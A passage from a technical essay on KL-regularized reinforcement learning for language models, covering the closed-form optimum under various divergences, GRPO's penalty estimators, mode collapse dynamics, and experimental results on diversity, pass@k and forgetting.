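Λ, like Z, makes the probabilities add up to one. It must exceed the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative or undefined. If some output that the reference can produce has the highest reward, exactly one value of Λ works, because the sum of the probabilities shrinks from arbitrarily large values toward zero as Λ increases from the highest reward.

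There is also a simple interpretation of Λ. Multiplying the condition at the maximum by π(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

Λ = E_π[r] + β,

with the expected reward taken under the optimum. In the five-output example from the previous section, at β = 0.5, the optimum has an acceptance rate of 0.81, and Λ is therefore 1.31. Unlike Z, Λ usually has no explicit formula, because the expected reward itself depends on Λ, and one has to find it numerically.

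The odds between two outputs are now

π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]·(Λ − r(y′))/(Λ − r(y)).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, which is why tied outputs keep their reference proportions here too.

For unequal rewards, the odds no longer depend exponentially on the difference in reward. Suppose there are only two outputs, equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.001. The better output is 200 times as likely as the other, compared with more than 10⁴³ times under the reverse-KL penalty. This target is much less extreme, but it still gives the better output 99.5% of the probability.

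The forward-KL penalty also does not turn training into a forward-KL fit. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, no fixed target h exists for which maximizing J_fwd follows the gradient of KL(h‖π). If G denotes the optimum, the exact cost of missing it is

J_fwd(G) − J_fwd(π) = β·Σ π_ref(y)·(u(y) − 1 − log u(y)), where u(y) = π(y)/G(y),

assuming that neither policy produces outputs the reference excludes. The cost becomes infinite if the policy drops anything that the reference produces. This is mode-covering in a sense, but what the policy has to cover is the reference, including its wrong answers.

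### The penalty in GRPO

Many developers who intend to use a reverse-KL penalty may in fact be using something closer to a forward one. GRPO compares the two models at each token and estimates the penalty from the sampled token as

w − 1 − log w, where w = π_ref(token)/π(token).

This estimate, known as K3, averages to the correct reverse KL. But training needs its gradient, which software normally computes with the sampled token held fixed. The result is (1 − w) times the gradient of log π(token), which averages under the policy to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists this among the properties of common estimators and notes that several earlier papers pointed it out. Its corrected version multiplies K3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient, which restores the reverse KL.

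The uncorrected update is not exactly a forward-KL penalty on whole outputs, because the policy generates the text before each token. Even so, when a model trained this way loses variety, the reverse direction of the penalty is unlikely to be the cause.

### Other divergences

The forward and reverse KL both belong to a large family called f-divergences. Each one has the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

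where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u·log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. Wang and colleagues use such penalties to generalize DPO. When f has an invertible derivative f′ and the optimum gives every output positive probability, it is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·(f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm plus 1, its inverse is an exponential, and λ comes out as the familiar factor 1/Z. For other divergences, λ has to stay inside the inverse function.

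Equal rewards again produce equal values of π(y)/π_ref(y), so tied outputs keep their reference proportions. This holds for every strictly convex f, even when f′ has no inverse at some of the required values. Redistributing a policy's probability among the tied outputs in the reference's proportions leaves the expected reward unchanged and, by strict convexity, lowers the penalty unless the proportions already matched. The argument requires a positive β and tied outputs that the reference can produce.

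Wang and colleagues require more than this in their theorem. The reference must give every output positive probability, f′ must be invertible, and f′ must be undefined at zero. They need the last condition because DPO infers rewards from the policy's probabilities, and if an output's optimal probability is zero, we can't tell how low its reward was. The forward KL, the reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more symmetric relative of the two, all meet the conditions.

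The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², has a finite derivative at zero, so its optimum can assign some outputs zero probability even when β is positive. But because f is strictly convex, outputs with equal reward either keep their relative proportions from the reference policy or all disappear together.

For total variation, f(u) = |u − 1|/2 isn't strictly convex, so the optimum need not be unique. In the five-output example, the accepted outputs have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. At any β below 1, the best policies move all the probability from the rejected outputs to the accepted ones without reducing any of these three. The policies (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) and (0.60, 0.22, 0.18, 0, 0) therefore have the same reward and penalty. The proportions among accepted outputs can change under total variation, but the objective doesn't favor a more even result.

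The table gives the acceptance rate in this example under each penalty:

| Penalty | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Shares among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.88 | 0.99995 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 |
| Forward KL | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.95 | 0.99998 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 |
| Chi-squared | 0.75 | 1 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | Not determined |

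The rows show how differently the acceptance rate can respond to β under each penalty. They can't be used to rank the divergences, because the same β represents a different strength under each one. Under the forward KL, the rate of wrong answers falls roughly in proportion to β, which makes near-perfect accuracy hard to reach. Under the chi-squared penalty, the optimum is exactly the filtered model whenever β is at most 0.25.

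### What a different divergence can change

A developer can replace either of the two reverse KLs. Replacing only the divergence from the optimum, for example by supervised training on samples from π*, does not change π*. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret methods that keep high-reward samples and train on them, such as STaR and RAFT, as approximating this kind of training, with the filter defining the target. Replacing this divergence can help only when the policy can't match the target or training doesn't reach it.

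Replacing the reverse-KL penalty changes the target distribution. It can alter how often the optimum fails, how sharply it favors a slightly higher reward, and how likely it is to produce outputs that are very rare under the reference. For example, suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, and every other output has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimum produces the correct answer with probability 2 × 10⁻²⁶ under the reverse-KL penalty and 0.9 under the forward-KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward-KL optimum can include outputs that the reference never produces, if their reward is higher than that of any output the reference can produce.

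This freedom has a drawback, because the forward-KL penalty is barely larger for text that is wildly implausible under the reference. If the output with probability 10⁻³⁰ were gibberish that the verifier accepted by mistake, its probability would also rise to 0.9.

No strictly convex f-divergence from the reference can change the proportions among outputs with equal rewards. To do that, a developer has to change the reward, as GX-Chen and colleagues propose, change the reference, or add a term of another kind. An entropy bonus is the simplest such term. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding η·H(π) to the ordinary objective gives an optimum proportional to

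π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η))·exp(r(y)/(β + η)).

The exponent on π_ref is less than one, which flattens the reference distribution. With η equal to β, odds of 99 to 1 between two equally good methods become about 10 to 1 if each method is a single output. But the flattening applies to every possible text, including nonsense, and the reward has less effect because it is divided by a larger number. If the penalty is removed and only the bonus remains, outputs with equal reward become equally likely. Reward differences still have an exponential effect, but the reference no longer makes well-written correct answers more likely than badly written ones.

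## Why a trained policy can end up far from the optimum

Dymetman distinguishes two gaps between π* and the trained policy. The misspecification gap is between π* and the best policy the network can represent, and the optimization gap is between that best policy and the one training reaches. Many common algorithms also follow the gradient of a slightly different objective, whose optimum may not be π*.

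### When the network cannot represent the target

The filtered model, which is the reference conditioned on acceptance, shows how much a network would have to compute. Its next-token probabilities are

π_f(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix)·A(prefix + token)/A(prefix),

where A(prefix) is the chance that the reference, writing on from that prefix, ends with an accepted output. An exact match therefore requires the network to know, at every word of a proof, how likely the reference would be to finish the proof correctly. Dymetman cites work by Lin and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, who found simple verifiers for which no standard autoregressive model (one that predicts each token from the tokens before it) can match the filtered model. The equivalence that Blondel and colleagues proved does not rule this out.

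Memorizing one accepted output is much easier than learning the optimal distribution, because the network only has to learn one token for each position. It then receives almost the full reward.

A small β makes this shortcut attractive because a slightly higher acceptance rate can then outweigh a large loss of variety. At β = 0.001, one percentage point of acceptance changes the objective as much as 10 nats of KL(π‖π*). If the network can gain the last percentage point only by giving up variety, doing so usually raises the objective.

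### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tests the argument on a problem small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens are equal. In the base model, the third token depends on both earlier ones. The model's probabilities are randomly drawn and mildly uneven, and about 35% of its outputs pass.

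The trained policy is a bigram model, whose third token can depend only on the second. After "0, 1" the filtered model always writes 0, and after "2, 1" it always writes 2, but a bigram model sees only the 1 in both cases. No setting of its 21 parameters reproduces the filtered model. Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the penalized objective for each of several values of β, with no sampling noise:

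| β | Entropy, in nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) at 37%, the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) at 63%, (1,1,1) at 20%, (2,2,2) at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) at 97%, (0,2,0) at 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) at 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) at 99.6% |

The entropy is about 3.1 nats when β is large and about 2.0 nats for the filtered model. As β decreases, the total variation distance from the filtered model first falls, because the policy drops rejected sequences, and then rises to about 0.67 as the policy concentrates on one accepted sequence.

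The same bigram class contains policies much closer to the filtered model. Dymetman found one with a total variation distance of about 0.37 and another with a forward KL of about 1.0 nat, compared with 6.3 nats for the collapsed policy. The pattern held for eight randomly generated base models, with an average acceptance rate of 99.6% and an average entropy of 0.23 nats at β = 0.02.

The policies closer to the optimum are not obviously better. The one with the lowest forward KL passes the verifier only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model, so a developer who wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy.

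Misspecification, which Dymetman blames for the collapse, can explain only part of it. A bigram policy can pass every time only if each middle token always follows the same first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine accepted sequences. One such policy copies the first token twice and can produce (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in any proportions. From Dymetman's figures, the filtered model gives (0,0,0) a probability of about 0.33 and the three copied sequences about 0.51 in total. The penalty is about 2.16 nats for always writing (0,0,0) and about 1.72 nats for writing all three in the reference's proportions. Both policies always pass, so the second has the higher objective at every positive β. Misspecification therefore accounts for the loss of six accepted sequences, but the further collapse from three to one means that gradient ascent did not reach the best bigram policy.

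### Collapse on the way to a reachable target

Dymetman also trained a full trigram model, which can represent the filtered model exactly. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, so the final policy depends on the path training takes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* explains how this can happen. It studies a policy with one adjustable score, or logit, for each outcome, and a softmax function that turns the logits into probabilities. The policy follows the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitesimally small steps, with no penalty. The odds between any two outcomes i and j then change at the rate

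d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j, where a_i = r_i − E_p[r].

The advantage a_i is the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability because a policy learns from an outcome only when it samples that outcome.

Suppose that i and j are both correct under a 0-or-1 reward and that the policy's acceptance rate is q. Both advantages are 1 − q, so the gap between their logits changes at a rate of (1 − q)·(p_i − p_j), and the likelier answer gains probability relative to the other even though their rewards are equal. With unequal rewards, a common answer can even gain relative to a rare one with a higher reward. For example, if three answers have rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, the average reward is 0.5, so the first answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 and the second's at 0.025.

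The effect is large in the earlier five-output example, where the reference probabilities are (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25) and the verifier accepts the first three. With a 0-or-1 reward the path has an exact solution, because the difference between 1/exp(logit) for any two accepted outputs stays constant throughout training. Starting from the reference and maximizing reward alone gives:

| Acceptance rate | Shares of the three accepted outputs |
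|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.11, 0.57, 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.04, 0.79, 0.17 |
| 99.9% | 0.01, 0.94, 0.05 |

Under π*, the shares would be 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 in every row. Most of the distortion appears while training removes the policy's last few errors.

When correct answers have equal rewards, the odds between two of them grow more and more slowly, because the factor 1 − q shrinks as errors disappear. The paper's conclusion that probability ratios grow exponentially is therefore too strong for this case. The paper also concludes that collapse is unavoidable, and in this model the initially most likely answer does take all the probability given unlimited time, unless another answer starts exactly tied with it.

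The paper also says that the rule holds whatever KL regularization a developer adds. Its proof contains no penalty, and adding one changes the rule. Each reward r_i is then replaced by

s_i = r_i − β·log(p_i/π_ref(i)),

and a_i becomes the difference between s_i and its average under the policy. A policy that gives every outcome some probability stops changing only when all the s_i are equal. Solving for p_i gives the closed form, so π* remains the fixed point.

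But the policy can take a very long time to return to the optimum. At the start of training in the five-output example, the reward shifts the log-odds between the second and first outputs at a rate of 0.06. Suppose the shares have reached 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05 and no errors remain. At β = 0.001, the penalty then moves the same log-odds back at a rate of about 0.0002, 300 times slower. This is partly because a rare output's logit barely moves under either the reward or the penalty. The penalty also has no effect at the very beginning, since its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference, so the first steps are the same for every β.

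This may explain why Dymetman's warm start helped. In the five-output example, the optimum at β = 0.2 produces outputs that pass 99.3% of the time, and its accepted outputs have the same proportions as the reference's. A run that continues from there at a smaller β starts with a factor 1 − q of 0.007 instead of 0.5, so the reward can distort those proportions much less.

Turner and Einhorn made an earlier argument about unequal rewards in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The standard update can keep raising the logit of "wedding" without limit, because the baseline it compares rewards with falls each time the model samples "party". They propose comparing each reward with the value already predicted for that same action, so a reward has no further effect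 once the model predicts it correctly. In the two-word example, the policy then settles at probabilities proportional to its initial probabilities times exp(r). This is the closed form at β = 1, although the method has no explicit penalty.

The test used a tiny transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own past moves. The policy did not collapse onto one action, but results varied between runs, and it may have been drifting toward choosing at random. Commenters objected that the learning rate caused the baseline to fluctuate and that poor exploration was a more likely cause of collapse. One pointed out that a policy should be nearly deterministic once the best action is clear.

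### Tests on language models

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* tests its remedy on the language model Gemma-3 4B. The remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. The tasks ask for causal graphs that fit some data, three-dimensional structures that fit a top view, and Boolean expressions that fit a set of inputs and outputs. Each problem has a known list of valid answers, which all earn a reward of 1, and training included a KL penalty. GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers on the three tasks, and the modified version recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. These results support the idea that weighting by frequency matters, but they don't show how much variety GRPO destroyed, because the comparison leaves out the model before RL training.

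A small grid experiment in the same paper is easier to compare with the optimum. Two endpoints have equal rewards, but 35 paths lead to the first and 7 to the second. An entropy bonus on whole paths would favor making all 42 equally likely, so the policy would reach the first endpoint 83% of the time. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up choosing it almost every time.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, compared models before and after training. Their benchmark has five kinds of problem, including graph coloring, arithmetic puzzles and Python programming. For each answer, the verifier reports whether it is correct and which solution it represents, so a mere change of wording doesn't count as a new solution. They measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions. Unlike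 pass@k, this figure doesn't rise just because the model is right more often.

On Qwen2.5-3B, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of problem. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

They also varied the weight of a KL penalty toward the initial model, using the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. A larger β preserved more diversity and gave a lower pass@8. The closed form predicts the lower pass@8 but not the greater diversity. When correct answers have equal rewards, π* keeps the reference's proportions among them at every β, so this measure of diversity should not depend on β for any one problem. The runs at small β therefore probably ended far from π*. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the test problems differed from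 the training problems, and the diversity average includes only problems with enough correct answers, a set that can change with β.

d'Aliberti and colleagues give the same explanation as the softmax analysis and add that a mode becomes harder to recover as it gets rarer, because the policy hardly ever samples it. Their remedy stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and keeps training on the stored examples, with equal weight for each. A variant weights the examples by how often the model found them and is otherwise identical. On graph coloring, equal weighting recovered about 0.6 more solutions per problem and raised pass@8 by 6.6 percentage points. This is fairly direct evidence for the feedback loop, since the two versions differ only in whether frequent solutions get more practice. Equal weighting is not a way of reaching π*, however, because it pushes toward equal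 use of the stored solutions and not toward the reference's proportions.

The largest commercial models also show little variety on this benchmark. On the third difficulty level of graph coloring, all 1,024 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. Determining whether reinforcement learning was responsible would require a comparable model from before that stage of training.

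### Concentration on one strategy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group outputs by their effect on training rather than their content. Two outputs belong to the same strategy if a training step that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and both respond similarly to steps taken on other outputs. On competition mathematics problems, solutions that used the same method were much more strongly linked in this way than those that used different methods.

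The main theorem covers GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, when they train on reward alone, without the KL penalty. Under the theorem, one strategy very likely holds nearly all the probability for a given problem after an initial period. The proof assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, that the algorithm refreshes its sampling policy at every step, and that the learning rate η and the output length L satisfy 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and outputs of a few thousand tokens would fit.

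A separate theorem shows that, under a penalty based on the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, the best strategy takes nearly all the probability when its reward exceeds the next best strategy's by a large enough multiple of β. The theorem does not apply to strategies with equal rewards, which keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference policy.

Treating each strategy as having a fixed reward can also greatly change the calculated optimum. Suppose a model initially uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. If training can only shift probability between the methods, the optimum at β = 0.1 has odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, in favor of the better method. If training can also remove the errors within each method, the closed form gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, because every correct answer has a reward of 1 whichever method produced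 it. The 20-to-1 odds result from restricting what the policy can change, so they are another case of misspecification.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose for a time and then fell abruptly. On AIME26, a set of competition problems, this eventually happened with all five training recipes they compared, including two with a divergence penalty. Reaching π* cannot explain such a fall, because its expected reward on a training prompt is never below the reference's. Huang and colleagues argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to be accurate across many problems, and that training eventually leaves it with too few. This argument depends on different problems needing different strategies, since one reliable method is enough for perfect accuracy on any single problem. They report that the sampled outputs' gradients became more similar, by one measure, before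 accuracy fell. That timing fits their account, but it doesn't show that lost strategies caused the fall.

### Algorithms with a different fixed point

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. With a 0-or-1 reward, the average update is the gradient of the acceptance rate q times a factor that depends on q and the group size. In groups of eight, this factor is about 1.9 when q is one half and approaches 2.6 as q nears 0 or 1.

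If the penalty's gradient is exact, the fixed point has the same form as π*, but with β divided by that factor. Correct answers therefore keep their reference proportions, but each prompt gets a somewhat weaker penalty than the developer specified. In very large groups the factor approaches 1/√(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. With groups this large, the optimum for a prompt that the reference solves half the time is the filtered model itself at any β below about 1.5. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, avoids this change to β.

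Some algorithms also weight updates by output length. GSPO, as Huang and colleagues define it, effectively divides the reward part of each output's update by the number of tokens. If two correct answers have 100 and 400 tokens, the reward part gets four times as much weight for the shorter one. Because equal rewards then have unequal effects, π* isn't the fixed point in general, and the balance among correct answers can shift toward short ones.

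#### Estimates of the penalty

Developers usually estimate the KL penalty from sampled tokens, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong gradient. Zhang and Ba compare several estimators that use w = π_ref(token)/π(token). The simplest, K1, is −log w. Its average is the KL divergence, but if a developer adds it directly to the loss, its average gradient is zero. The penalty then contributes only noise, and training has the same fixed points as it would with reward alone. If the developer instead puts the same quantity, computed for the whole output, into the reward as a penalty, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models, the gradient is correct and π* remains the fixed point. The estimator K2, (log w)²/2, has the wrong average value but the right gradient for a single token.

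Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. Per unit of β, the correct penalty lowers the first token's logit and raises the second's, each at a rate of 0.20. K2 gives the same pull, K1 gives none, and K3, the estimator in GRPO, gives a pull of 0.40. As the previous section explained, K3 has the gradient of the forward KL. When the output is a single token, K3's fixed point is therefore the forward-KL optimum. This optimum differs from π*, but like π*, it keeps the reference's proportions among answers with equal reward.

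K3's average pull toward restoring a lost answer is much stronger than the correct pull, but it depends on very rare samples. If the second token's probability has fallen to one in a million, the correct pull on its logit is about 0.000014, while K3's average pull is about 0.5. Nearly all of that average comes from the one sample in a million that contains the lost token, and that sample has a weight of 500,000. A batch of a few thousand samples will usually miss it, so the actual update will be close to zero.

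#### Penalties on single tokens

Even an exact penalty at each token need not give the gradient of the penalty on the whole output. Zhang and Ba show that the whole-output gradient accounts for each token's effect on the divergence at that token and all later ones, while the token-level version includes only the divergence at that token. They recommend the token-level version for long reasoning because it worked better in their experiments, though they acknowledge that the whole-output version matches the stated objective.

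The difference can change the proportions among equally good answers. Suppose the reference policy begins with A or B equally often, every answer beginning with A is correct, and half of those beginning with B are. As β approaches zero, the probability that π* begins with A approaches two-thirds. A policy trained with the token-level penalty learns to avoid the wrong answers after B, but the penalty for doing so doesn't count against choosing B. Both first tokens then lead to a reward of about 1, so the policy begins with each half the time. Its first tokens are more varied than those of π*, but this means the fixed point of training is no longer π*.

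#### A reference that moves

Zhang and Ba also replace the fixed reference with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. After each step, the reference's new weights are η times its old weights plus 1 − η times the policy's current weights, where η is slightly below one (and is not the learning rate). If training converges, the reference equals the policy, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The reward's gradient must then be zero too, so the fixed points are those of reward alone, and π* for the original reference need not be one of them.

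This penalty slows training without setting a limit on how far the policy can go. For small steps and a steady reward gradient, their equations imply that the policy moves at a fraction

(1 − η)/(1 − η + c)

of its unpenalized speed. The number c is the learning rate times β times a measure of how strongly the policy's outputs respond to a change of weights in that direction. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.09, the policy moves at a tenth of the speed. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the fraction is zero, so the policy eventually stops at a finite distance. The moving reference can also make training unstable, which happens when c exceeds 1 + η.

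A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the method and a more precise KL estimate reached 53.9% accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. The method may well be a good way to train models, but higher accuracy isn't evidence that the policy is closer to π*.

#### Stopping early or dropping the penalty

Early stopping doesn't change the fixed point π*, but it ends the run before the policy reaches it. Since the penalty has little effect in the first steps, the result of a short run depends more on the learning rate and the number of steps than on β. Developers can have good reasons to stop early, such as the sudden loss of accuracy that Huang and colleagues observed. Stopping early also limits the distortion. In the five-output example, the least likely correct answer has a share of 0.11 at 90% acceptance, compared with 0.01 at 99.9% acceptance.

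Without a KL penalty, π* is not defined, and every policy that always earns the top reward is a fixed point. Under the idealized softmax dynamics, probability gradually concentrates on the correct answer that was most likely at the start. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, and sampling noise can decide which answer becomes most likely. Two runs that start from the same model can therefore end up concentrated on different correct answers, even though both maximize the reward.

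## What policies gain and lose in experiments

A developer who gives each user one answer cares mainly about single-sample accuracy. Someone who can check many candidates, such as proofs that a computer can verify, needs only one to be right, so variety matters too. Experiments tend to show large gains in single-sample accuracy, but smaller gains or even losses in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, when k is large.

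Several of these experiments compare the reverse KL with other divergences. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing whether switching divergences changed the target distribution, how training fits the policy to a fixed target, or only the path training takes.

### Accuracy when one answer is enough

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write database queries in the language SQL. They tested it on Bird, the benchmark it trained on, and on Spider, which covers other kinds of database. "Greedy" accuracy comes from always choosing the most likely next token. All figures are percentages:

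| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL, weight 0.01 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon, weight 0.2 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

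Greedy accuracy on Bird rose by 16 to 20 points under every method. Most of that gain did not come from the penalty, since GRPO and DAPO achieved it without one. With a reverse-KL weight above 0.02, the model no longer outperformed DAPO.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, GRPO raised Llama's average single-sample accuracy by only 0.93 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, improved by about 20%.

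Longer training can reverse the gain. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, both without a KL penalty and with one that used the checkpoint as its reference. Without the penalty, accuracy on AIME24 began to fall at once, even though the reward on the training problems kept rising. A penalty with β set to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the fall. Setting β to 1 prevented it, but accuracy stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

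On a training problem that the reference solves half the time, the closed-form optimum at β = 1 succeeds 73% of the time, so the closed form doesn't explain why progress stopped at β = 1. Either training did not reach that optimum or the improvement did not carry over to the test problems.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute a similar decline to the loss of rare words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. GRPO training made these words less likely to appear as low-probability choices. Adding an entropy bonus made performance collapse sooner, because the bonus also encouraged irrelevant words.

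One remedy builds a proxy distribution from the policy itself by removing every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescaling the rest. A forward KL term from the proxy then protects rare tokens that survived this filter but appeared in an answer with a below-average reward. On Qwen3-14B-Base, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks reached 60.17%, 2.66 points higher than with earlier methods. The remedy changes the training path, and its proxy moves with the policy, so this result does not test a penalty toward a fixed reference.

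### Coverage when many attempts count

In formal mathematics, one correct proof is enough, but finding it may take many different attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks them automatically. They started with 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing.

The model trained with GRPO without a penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the base model but a lower pass@16. It succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on many problems that the base model solved only some of the time. However, it failed to solve other problems that the base model could solve in the same number of attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

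In this experiment, a strong reverse-KL penalty (β = 0.1) prevented most of the loss of coverage. Only three problems became unsolved, but fewer problems improved than under GRPO without a penalty.

Rare solutions have a large effect on pass@256. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 256 independent attempts contain a correct proof about 92% of the time. If training lowers the success rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%. Pass@1 on the problem drops by less than one percentage point, and raising the success rate on another problem from 50% to 95% more than makes up for this in the average. The second change adds almost nothing to average pass@256, because pass@256 on that problem was already close to 100%.

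In the SQL experiment, too, every method in the table had a lower pass@16 than the base model on Bird, the training task. The drop was 7.3 points for GRPO without a penalty, 3.2 for the reverse KL and 3.4 for the forward KL. With more attempts, up to 256, the forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon methods did better than the reverse KL, which still did better than GRPO.

Training can also increase coverage. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Li and colleagues averaged pass@k over seven mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64. The average rose from 65.4% for the base model to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with the reverse KL, 70.4% with the forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon. On the harder AIME25 problems, however, pass@64 fell from 56.7% (17 problems solved) to 50.0% (15) with GRPO and 40.0% (12) with the reverse KL.

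#### Plausible outputs

The penalty is also meant to keep the policy away from text that is improbable under the reference. To examine this, Kruszewski and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to one problem from each trained model and measured their probability under the base model. The solutions from every model had high probability, including those from the GRPO model, which was trained without the penalty (β = 0).

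The penalty can't explain that result. A policy that starts at the base model and learns from its own samples will mostly reinforce text that is already likely under the base model. But a single problem is little evidence, and a model can rarely earn reward with strange text when a strict proof checker grades it.

### Keeping earlier skills

Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own samples, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This is a relative claim, so a model trained with online reinforcement learning can still forget a good deal.

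Li and colleagues found substantial forgetting after reinforcement learning. They tested the SQL-trained Llama models on six sets of mathematics problems, again using pass@k with k between 8 and 64:

| Training on SQL | Average pass@k on mathematics |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 60.2% |

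The model trained with the reverse-KL penalty forgot more than the models trained without a penalty. Li and colleagues conclude that reverse KL makes the model focus too narrowly on the training data. The closed form neither supports nor contradicts this, because it describes the optimum only on the training prompts, which were all SQL. If training had included mathematics prompts with a constant reward, the optimum on those prompts would have been the reference policy. The forgetting occurred because weight changes made for SQL also affected answers to mathematics problems.

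The forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon methods rely on rehearsal. Before training, Li and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt from the reference. A prompt counts as mastered if enough of its answers are correct (at least six for Llama). Mastered prompts are then trained only on the divergence loss, and the others only on the reward. With the forward KL, the divergence loss amounts to supervised training on stored correct answers from the reference.

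Even a small amount of rehearsal helped. In one Jensen–Shannon run, only the 692 prompts (about 8% of the data) with eight correct answers out of eight counted as mastered, and Pass@16 on Spider was 87.2%, compared with 80.6% for GRPO. Another run applied both the reward and the divergence loss to every prompt. Pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird, slightly above the base model, and to 90.3% on Spider. But greedy accuracy on Bird was only 57.4%, lower than with any method in the first table, so the extra coverage made the model less useful for getting a single answer.

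#### Preserving only the correct answers

A penalty on the whole distribution also preserves the reference's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the forward KL into three parts to show this. If the reference has acceptance rate A and the policy has acceptance rate q, then

KL(π_ref‖π) = KL(coin A‖coin q) + A·KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − A)·KL(π_ref⁻‖π⁻).

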